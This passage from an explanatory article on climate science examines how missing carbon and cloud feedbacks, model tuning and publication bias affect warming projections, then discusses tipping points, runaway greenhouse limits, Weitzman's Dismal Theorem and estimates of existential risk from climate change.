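Observations also reflect some carbon feedbacks. If extra fires have already added carbon dioxide to the air, the measured concentration includes it. A modeller who leaves out fire but matches the measurements will end up with modelled plants that absorb too little carbon, which partly makes up for the omission. But most of the carbon that warming could release from permafrost is still in the ground, so today's measurements can't show how fast it will come out.

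When Sloughter and colleagues added wetland methane to MAGICC, they avoided counting past emissions twice. They used measured methane concentrations up to 2015, then set the feedback so that emissions continued smoothly from that year's level and it added only the methane caused by later warming.

People who argue publicly about missing feedbacks often skip this step. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Our Climate Projections Miss (Some Assembly Required)* (2026) says that projections undercount three things: Earth's falling reflectivity, warming-induced emissions, and the warming that air pollution has hidden. It concludes that they "add up" to a worse outlook than models show. But cleaner air is one reason Earth reflects less sunlight, as the article says, so the first and third overlap. Climate models also already include cooling from air pollution, and the extra sunlight absorbed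 so far has affected the temperatures that researchers use for calibration. Warming-induced emissions are the most plausible separate addition of the three.

Recalibration can also offset a change that would otherwise raise the forecast. In *Changes in IPCC Scenario Assessment Emulators Between SR1.5 and AR6 Unraveled*, Nicholls compares the emulators used for the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C with those used for its next full assessment. A higher estimate of past warming raised the projections, but the newer emulators also matched the assessed response to emissions more closely, which lowered them by nearly the same amount. The final temperatures differed by only about 0.1 °C.

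### How tuning can hide a missing feedback

Complex models don't go through the same formal calibration, but modellers do tune them by adjusting uncertain settings until the model behaves realistically. Tuning can hide one error by offsetting it with another. The table shows an invented example, with forcing in watts per square metre.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas forcing so far | 3.0 | 3.0 |
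| Forcing from air pollution so far | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Warming per watt per square metre | 0.50 °C | 0.40 °C |
| **Warming so far** | **1.0 °C** | **1.0 °C** |
| Future greenhouse gas forcing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Future forcing from air pollution | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Future warming** | **2.4 °C** | **2.0 °C** |

Both models match past warming perfectly. If Model A is right, Model B lacks an amplifying feedback but also underestimates the cooling from pollution, which makes up for the missing warming. Once the air is cleaner, these errors no longer offset each other, so Model B's forecast is too low. If Model B is right, Model A has too much feedback and its forecast is too high. Matching past warming doesn't show which model is wrong.

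Tuning can even make a correct improvement look like a mistake. Suppose Model A is right and the modellers add the missing feedback to Model B. Model B now warms by 0.50 °C per watt, so its past warming rises to 1.25 °C, which is too much. Unless the modellers also correct the pollution in Model B, they may conclude that the new feedback is unrealistic and remove it.

Some modellers have deliberately tuned a model's climate sensitivity. In *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (2020), Mauritsen and Roeckner describe how their team adjusted the clouds in a German model whose previous version had warmed too much over the 20th century. They aimed for a sensitivity of about 3 °C to match the observed warming better. They also report a survey of 23 modellers, in which about a third said matching 20th-century warming was very important or decisive when they developed a model, while 30% said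 they would not consider it at all.

The pattern effect is also a reason to suspect that tuning models to recent decades makes them slightly too insensitive. Tuning them to a wrong estimate of pollution could make them either too sensitive or too insensitive.

### Do scientists understate or overstate warming?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and may fear accusations of alarmism. The paper suggests this makes them demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. Its examples include predictions of Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

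The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections fit this argument, because their main range left out faster ice flow. Global temperature projections fit it less well, because the early ones that Hausfather and colleagues tested were too high about as often as too low.

A simpler explanation for the sea level case than fear of drama is that the IPCC had too little research to quantify faster ice flow. Leaving out processes that are hard to quantify can bias a forecast in either direction. But most of the large processes known to be omitted release greenhouse gases, so leaving them out probably makes temperature forecasts based on human emissions too low.

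Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, found signs of the opposite habit in 48 estimates of climate sensitivity from 16 studies. Imprecise estimates should normally scatter widely on both sides of the true value, but most of the imprecise ones in this sample were high, so researchers may have chosen not to publish low ones. After correcting for this imbalance, Reckova and Irsova estimated a sensitivity of only 1.4 to 2.3 °C.

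But estimates of climate sensitivity can show the same imbalance even if researchers publish all their results. Because of the way feedbacks multiply warming, high estimates are less precise. A test that counts imprecise high estimates as a sign of missing low ones can therefore indicate a bias that doesn't exist.

The corrected range also conflicts with later evidence. Most of it lies below the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, and models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C failed to reproduce the satellite measurements of sunlight and heat. Publication bias may still have raised some estimates, but probably by less than Reckova and Irsova calculated.

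Scientists can also emphasize alarming results even when all results are published. Ripple and colleagues report that the bottom of the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity rose from 1.5 to 2.5 °C, which they call "more devastating". They don't mention that the top of the range fell from 4.5 to 4 °C at the same time.

Both habits may exist, since interest in alarming results could influence which studies researchers write and journals publish, while caution could influence what a large assessment accepts. Neither effect is measured well enough to justify raising or lowering a temperature forecast. Adding a separate margin for caution would also risk more double counting, because the best example of caution is leaving out processes that are hard to quantify, and a forecast that adds those processes has already corrected for that omission.

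### Adjusting a forecast for missed feedbacks

Climate Action Tracker is a research project that projects warming from countries' policies and promises. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) estimates that current policies would lead to 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.1 to 3.3 °C. How much should missed feedbacks change that estimate?

The 2.6 °C forecast is the median of many runs of the climate emulator MAGICC. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature*, the emulator is calibrated against complex models, including their climate sensitivity and carbon cycles. The forecast therefore already includes fast feedbacks, such as water vapour and clouds, and a typical weakening of the land and ocean sinks.

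Climate Action Tracker's forecast probably leaves out extra methane from wetlands and fresh waters, as all versions of MAGICC before 7.6 did. Older versions are still in use. For example, the regional emulator in *GCMagicc v1* (2026) takes its global temperatures from version 7.5.3. Climate Action Tracker doesn't list the feedbacks in its setup, so the forecast may already include some carbon from permafrost and fire.

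Permafrost, wildfires, wetlands and fresh waters would together add about 0.3 ± 0.2 °C of warming by 2100 in the middle emissions scenario. This combined figure is better to use than the sum of the four separate figures. Abernethy and Poulter explain that the sum is higher because the heating effect of carbon dioxide and methane doesn't rise in proportion to their concentration.

Deciding how much to widen the range takes judgement, because no data can show the size of a feedback that nobody has identified. With ocean heat uptake included, an overlooked feedback with a factor of 0.05 would change a forecast of 2.6 °C by about 0.2 °C. The calculation below adds an uncertainty of that size in both directions and leaves the central estimate unchanged.

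The starting forecast also needs a standard deviation. A value of 0.4 °C gives a 90% range about 1.3 °C wide. That is close to the width of Climate Action Tracker's range, and to the IPCC's very likely range for its middle scenario. If the three uncertainties are independent, their squares add up:

total standard deviation = √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.49 °C

The table shows each step, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

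| Calculation | Central estimate | 90% range | Chance of more than 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 2.6 °C | 1.9–3.3 °C | 16% |
| Add the named omissions | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.6 °C | 41% |
| Widen the range for unnamed feedbacks | 2.9 °C | 2.1–3.7 °C | 42% |
| The same, if the forecast already counted half of the named omissions | 2.75 °C | 2.0–3.5 °C | 29% |
| The same, if it already counted all of them | 2.6 °C | 1.9–3.3 °C | 19% |

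The named omissions matter much more than the unnamed ones. They raise the central estimate by 0.3 °C and more than double the chance of passing 3 °C. If the forecast already includes half of them, the rest add only 0.15 ± 0.1 °C, and the chance of passing 3 °C falls from 42% to 29%. Finding out which feedbacks a forecast includes can therefore matter as much as estimating their strength.

Treating the uncertainties as independent makes the top of the range too low, because a planet that is more sensitive than expected will also release more carbon. The combined estimate for the middle scenario equals 25% of the warming after 2020. At that rate, these sources would add about 0.35 °C to a forecast of 2.6 °C but more than 0.5 °C to one of 3.3 °C. Allowing for this raises the top of the widened range from 3.7 to about 3.9 °C. Sloughter and colleagues found a similar effect when they added wetland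 methane alone. The warmest scenarios gained the most warming, and the range of temperatures in 2100 became roughly 10% wider.

The calculation also includes no central value for the dampening effects that models omit. The study of more realistic photosynthesis, for example, measured plant growth, not temperature. If such effects reduced warming by 0.1 °C, the central estimate would be 2.8 °C instead of 2.9 °C. But the 0.3 °C excludes nitrous oxide from warming soils, which would increase it.

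Centring the unnamed feedbacks on zero is also debatable. Ripple and colleagues' list suggests that they are more likely to amplify warming, since 79% of the feedbacks with a known direction do so. Suppose an unnamed feedback would change the forecast by 0.2 °C and has a 79% chance of being amplifying. On average it would add:

0.2 × (0.79 − 0.21) = 0.12 °C

Even taken at face value, the count would therefore raise this forecast by only about 0.1 °C.

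Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) raises the 2025 starting figure to 2.7 °C for current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. The increase comes mostly from updated historical data and refined policy projections, not from major policy changes. With the same additions, the central estimate becomes 3.0 °C, or 2.85 °C if the forecast already included half of the named omissions.

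Other groups start from different figures. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme put warming under current policies at 2.8 °C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Skeptical Science (2025) compared that year's estimates and found central values from 2.4 to 2.9 °C. This 0.5 °C range is larger than the correction for missed feedbacks.

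## Could missed feedbacks make warming catastrophic?

Missed feedbacks could make severe warming considerably worse. There is little evidence that they could make the planet much hotter by themselves, and they almost certainly can't boil the oceans.

People use "runaway warming" for three different outcomes. In a true runaway greenhouse, Earth can't shed as much heat as it absorbs, and the oceans evaporate. In a self-sustaining shift, feedbacks push the climate several degrees higher even after people cut their emissions. The third outcome is warming at the top of the forecast range, for example 4 °C by 2100 instead of 3 °C.

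### Could the oceans boil away?

A warmer surface normally sends more heat to space. Much of that heat escapes at infrared wavelengths that water vapour barely absorbs. If the air became hot and moist enough, water vapour would block these wavelengths too, and only the upper atmosphere could radiate to space. The radiating layer would stay between about −23 and 27 °C however hot the surface became, so the planet's heat loss would stop rising. If Earth absorbed more sunlight than this limit, it would keep heating until the oceans had evaporated.

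Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated that the radiation limit for a cloudless atmosphere of pure steam is 282 watts per square metre, compared with an earlier consensus of 310. They calculated that such an atmosphere would absorb 294 watts of sunlight per square metre, compared with an earlier estimate of 222. These figures imply that an Earth wrapped in steam would stay hot even under today's sunlight, whereas the earlier ones implied that it would lose more heat than it gained and cool down.

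Earth now absorbs only about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre. Clouds cool the planet overall, because they reflect about 50 watts per square metre and trap only 26, and dry air lets more heat escape to space. Goldblatt and colleagues conclude that Earth needs both clouds and dry air to avoid a runaway greenhouse.

In one set of calculations, warming from today's climate at first increases heat loss to space more than absorbed sunlight, which pushes the temperature back down. The largest gap between the two acts as a barrier to runaway warming. It was 24 watts per square metre with pre-industrial greenhouse gases, 18 in 2100 after very high emissions, and 8 in a more extreme case. The barrier disappeared at 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about 70 times today's level.

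For comparison, the IPCC's likely range for the cloud feedback spans 0.6 watts per square metre per °C. Over 5 °C of warming, that uncertainty amounts to 3 watts per square metre, a sixth of the barrier in the very high scenario.

Earth also avoided a runaway greenhouse during the hot Eocene, when carbon dioxide and temperature were both higher than people expect in the foreseeable future, although the Sun was about 1% weaker. This is the main reason Goldblatt and colleagues think human emissions are unlikely to trigger a runaway. But the past can't show how large the safety margin was, and people could only be here to study it if the oceans had not boiled. Their model also treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and represents low clouds by making the ground brighter.

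### The hothouse Earth argument

Over a limited range of temperatures, feedbacks could outweigh the extra heat the planet loses as it warms, without causing a runaway greenhouse. The planet would warm through that range and settle at a higher temperature.

*Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Rockström and colleagues, 2018) argues that warming of as little as 2 °C might set off this kind of shift, to a state it calls Hothouse Earth. It describes a cascade in which one change triggers the next. For example, meltwater from Greenland could disrupt the Atlantic circulation, which would let heat build up in the Southern Ocean and speed up ice loss in East Antarctica. The 2 °C figure is a deliberately cautious judgement about where a cascade might begin, not the result of simulating one.

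"Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene" gives a modest estimate of carbon feedbacks. It estimates that in a world about 2 °C warmer, thawing permafrost, dying forests, ocean bacteria and weaker carbon sinks would add 0.47 °C by 2100, with a range of 0.24 to 0.66 °C. More than half comes from the weaker sinks, which most forecasts already include to some extent. If the added warming caused further feedbacks in the same proportion, the 0.47 °C would lead to another 0.11 °C, then 0.03 °C, and the total would settle at about 2.6 °C.

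Steffen and colleagues would object that the effects may not stay proportional, and that some feedbacks small in 2100 could grow over centuries. Both are possible, so the case for a hothouse depends on how much warming could come from the parts of the climate that have thresholds.

In *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026) say the planet could become committed to a hothouse long before the hothouse arrives. They cite model results in which temporarily overshooting a temperature limit raises the risk of crossing thresholds by up to 72%. They give no probability for a hothouse and say scientists have no precise answer on whether the world is now at risk of one.

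### How much warming could tipping points add?

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which a change in part of the climate keeps going by itself. An ice sheet can have one because melting lowers its surface into warmer air, which speeds up the melting. But an ice sheet that keeps melting doesn't necessarily make the whole planet keep warming.

In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each proposed tipping point. The table gives their best estimates for the nine they consider most important to the global climate, with the range for each threshold in brackets.

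| Change | Threshold | Time to unfold | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years | +0.13 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
| Deep mixing stops in the seas south of Greenland | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years | −0.5 °C |
| Low-lying parts of the East Antarctic ice sheet collapse | 3.0 °C (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
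| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years | +0.1 to +0.2 °C |
| Northern permafrost collapses | 4.0 °C (3.0–6.0) | 50 years | +0.2 to +0.4 °C |
| Atlantic circulation collapses | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years | −0.5 °C |
| Arctic winter sea ice disappears | 6.3 °C (4.5–8.7) | 20 years | +0.6 °C |
| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 7.5 °C (5.0–10.0) | Over 10,000 years | +0.6 °C |

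If 4 °C of warming triggered every change that adds warming and has a threshold at or below that level, those changes would together add 0.5 to 0.8 °C, though the ice sheets' share would take thousands of years to appear. Total warming would be at most 4.8 °C. That is well below the best estimate for the next threshold, 6.3 °C, but slightly above the bottom of its range. On these estimates, the added warming would probably not trigger another such change.

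The two changes in ocean circulation would cool the planet on average but would still do enormous damage. If the Atlantic circulation collapsed, some regions would cool by 4 to 10 °C, and monsoons in Africa and Asia would weaken.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues have low confidence in most of their estimates of how tipping points would affect temperature. They assessed each tipping point separately, although crossing one tends to make others more likely. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would also reduce how much carbon nature absorbs. Permafrost collapse is especially doubtful, because other researchers have found no single temperature at which permafrost would thaw everywhere.

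Later work has lowered some of the thresholds. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 Summary* (2025) puts the likely threshold for the Atlantic circulation at around 2 °C, half the 2022 estimate. It also warns that deforestation and warming together put the Amazon at risk below 2 °C. Crossing a threshold sooner brings the harm forward but doesn't by itself increase the effect on global temperature.

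Ripple and colleagues point out that 10 of 16 tipping elements could add to warming, but this count, like their longer list of feedbacks, doesn't measure how much. The two largest effects, from the loss of Arctic winter sea ice and most of East Antarctica's ice, probably begin only above 6 °C of warming.

### Could low clouds break up?

The breakup of low cloud sheets over subtropical oceans is the best example of a possible missed feedback that could add several degrees of warming. The cloud tops lose heat to the drier air above, and the cooled air sinks. This stirs the air below and carries moisture up from the sea to the cloud. Extra carbon dioxide and water vapour above the cloud send more heat back down, so the tops cool less and the stirring weakens. If the stirring becomes too weak, the sheet loses its moisture and breaks into scattered clouds, and the dark sea below absorbs much more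 sunlight.

In a detailed simulation published in 2019, the cloud sheets broke up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which added about 8 °C to global warming. The sheets returned only when carbon dioxide fell below 300 parts per million, which is less than today's level. Global climate models can't simulate the air movements involved, so they could easily miss the break-up.

But the simulation covered only a small patch of ocean, and the researchers had to extrapolate to the whole planet. They checked the 8 °C with a rough calculation. Losing the sheets would add about 6.5 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight, averaged over the globe. They assumed that each watt causes 1.2 °C of warming, as in the more sensitive climate models. With the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, each watt causes about 0.8 °C, and the result is 5 °C, which would still be catastrophic.

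The carbon dioxide level at which the clouds break up is also uncertain. The researchers used a simple formula for the large-scale sinking of air over the clouds. When they let the sinking weaken as the planet warmed, the threshold rose to 1,400 or even 2,200 parts per million.

*Exploring Subtropical Stratocumulus Multiple Equilibria Using a Mixed-Layer Model* (Salazar and Tziperman, 2023) reproduced the break-up in a much simpler model. This supports the basic mechanism but isn't independent evidence for the threshold, because Salazar and Tziperman tuned their model to match the 2019 result. They also found the break-up very sensitive to the formulas for rain and for how dry air mixes into the cloud. Armstrong McKay and colleagues classify the break-up as an uncertain tipping point.

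Reaching 1,200 parts per million would take far more carbon dioxide than current policies imply. That concentration is just over two doublings from the pre-industrial level, or about 6.3 °C of long-run warming at 3 °C per doubling, before any clouds break up. Carbon feedbacks alone couldn't raise carbon dioxide that far, because about 1,650 billion more tonnes of carbon would have to stay in the air, slightly more than all the carbon in northern permafrost soils. The danger would come mainly from people burning fossil fuels heavily for another century or more.

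### Does a small chance of disaster dominate the cost?

Warming can be catastrophic without sustaining itself. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that unlikely but extreme warming could matter more to climate policy than the most probable outcome.

Economists calculate an expected cost by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of warming makes an outcome a quarter as likely but 10 times as costly. Warming of around 10 °C then contributes 2.5 times as much to the expected cost as warming of around 5 °C, 20 °C contributes 2.5 times as much again, and the total grows without limit as higher temperatures are included.

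Weitzman argues that uncertainty about the climate gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail, because nobody has observed extreme warming. A fat tail means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. In the standard economic formula, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected value of protecting future income infinite, a result known as the Dismal Theorem.

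Weitzman's numbers rely heavily on a missed feedback. He averaged 22 studies and got a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, which corresponds to a feedback factor of 0.828. He then added 0.067 for the carbon feedback that Torn and Harte had estimated from ice cores:

1.2 / (1 − 0.895) = about 11.5 °C

After rounding, he assumed that warming within about two centuries had a 5% chance of exceeding 10 °C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20 °C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

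These estimates now look much too high. The IPCC's current range leaves about a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. Adding the same carbon feedback raises that threshold to 6.9 °C instead of 11.5 °C. The oceans would also delay much of this warming, especially if the climate is very sensitive.

The infinite result is also weak because it requires both temperature and losses to have no effective upper limit. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. People can't lose more than everything they have, and a limit on losses keeps the expected cost finite. Weitzman avoids infinity by limiting how much society would pay to prevent the end of civilization, but his answer then depends on the limit he chooses. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more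 committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

An unlikely disaster can account for most of the expected loss from warming even if the damage it would do is finite. Suppose there is a 95% chance of losing 3% of the world's income and a 5% chance of losing 80%. The expected loss is 6.85% of income, and the 5% chance of disaster contributes 4 percentage points of that.

Missed feedbacks have their largest proportional effect on these unlikely outcomes. In the earlier calculation for current policies, the starting forecast put the chance of warming above 4 °C by 2100 at far less than 1%. Adding the known omissions and widening the range raises that chance to about 1%, or to 3 to 4% if a more sensitive planet also releases more carbon.

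### Estimates of existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change will cause one within a century at about 1 in 1,000. The only direct way Ord knew for warming to do this was by making the planet too hot through a runaway or similar greenhouse effect, but Ord couldn't rule out unknown mechanisms. Ord thought the best evidence against them was that the burst of warming 56 million years ago didn't cause a mass extinction.

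In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases, including feedbacks missing from models, tipping cascades and the break-up of low clouds. They also worry that warming could contribute to famine, war and state failure, and so could threaten civilization without making Earth uninhabitable. They don't estimate the probability of these outcomes.

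John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) gives a lower figure than Ord's. Halstead struggled to get the risk of direct extinction above 1 in 100,000, partly because he expects lower emissions and because life survived much hotter periods. Much of the gap could exist because Ord's figure includes collapse and indirect effects such as war.

We can't tell from climate science which figure is closer to the truth. The evidence on feedbacks supports a low probability of warming that would kill everyone directly, but we can learn little from it about how societies would cope with 4 or 5 °C of warming.
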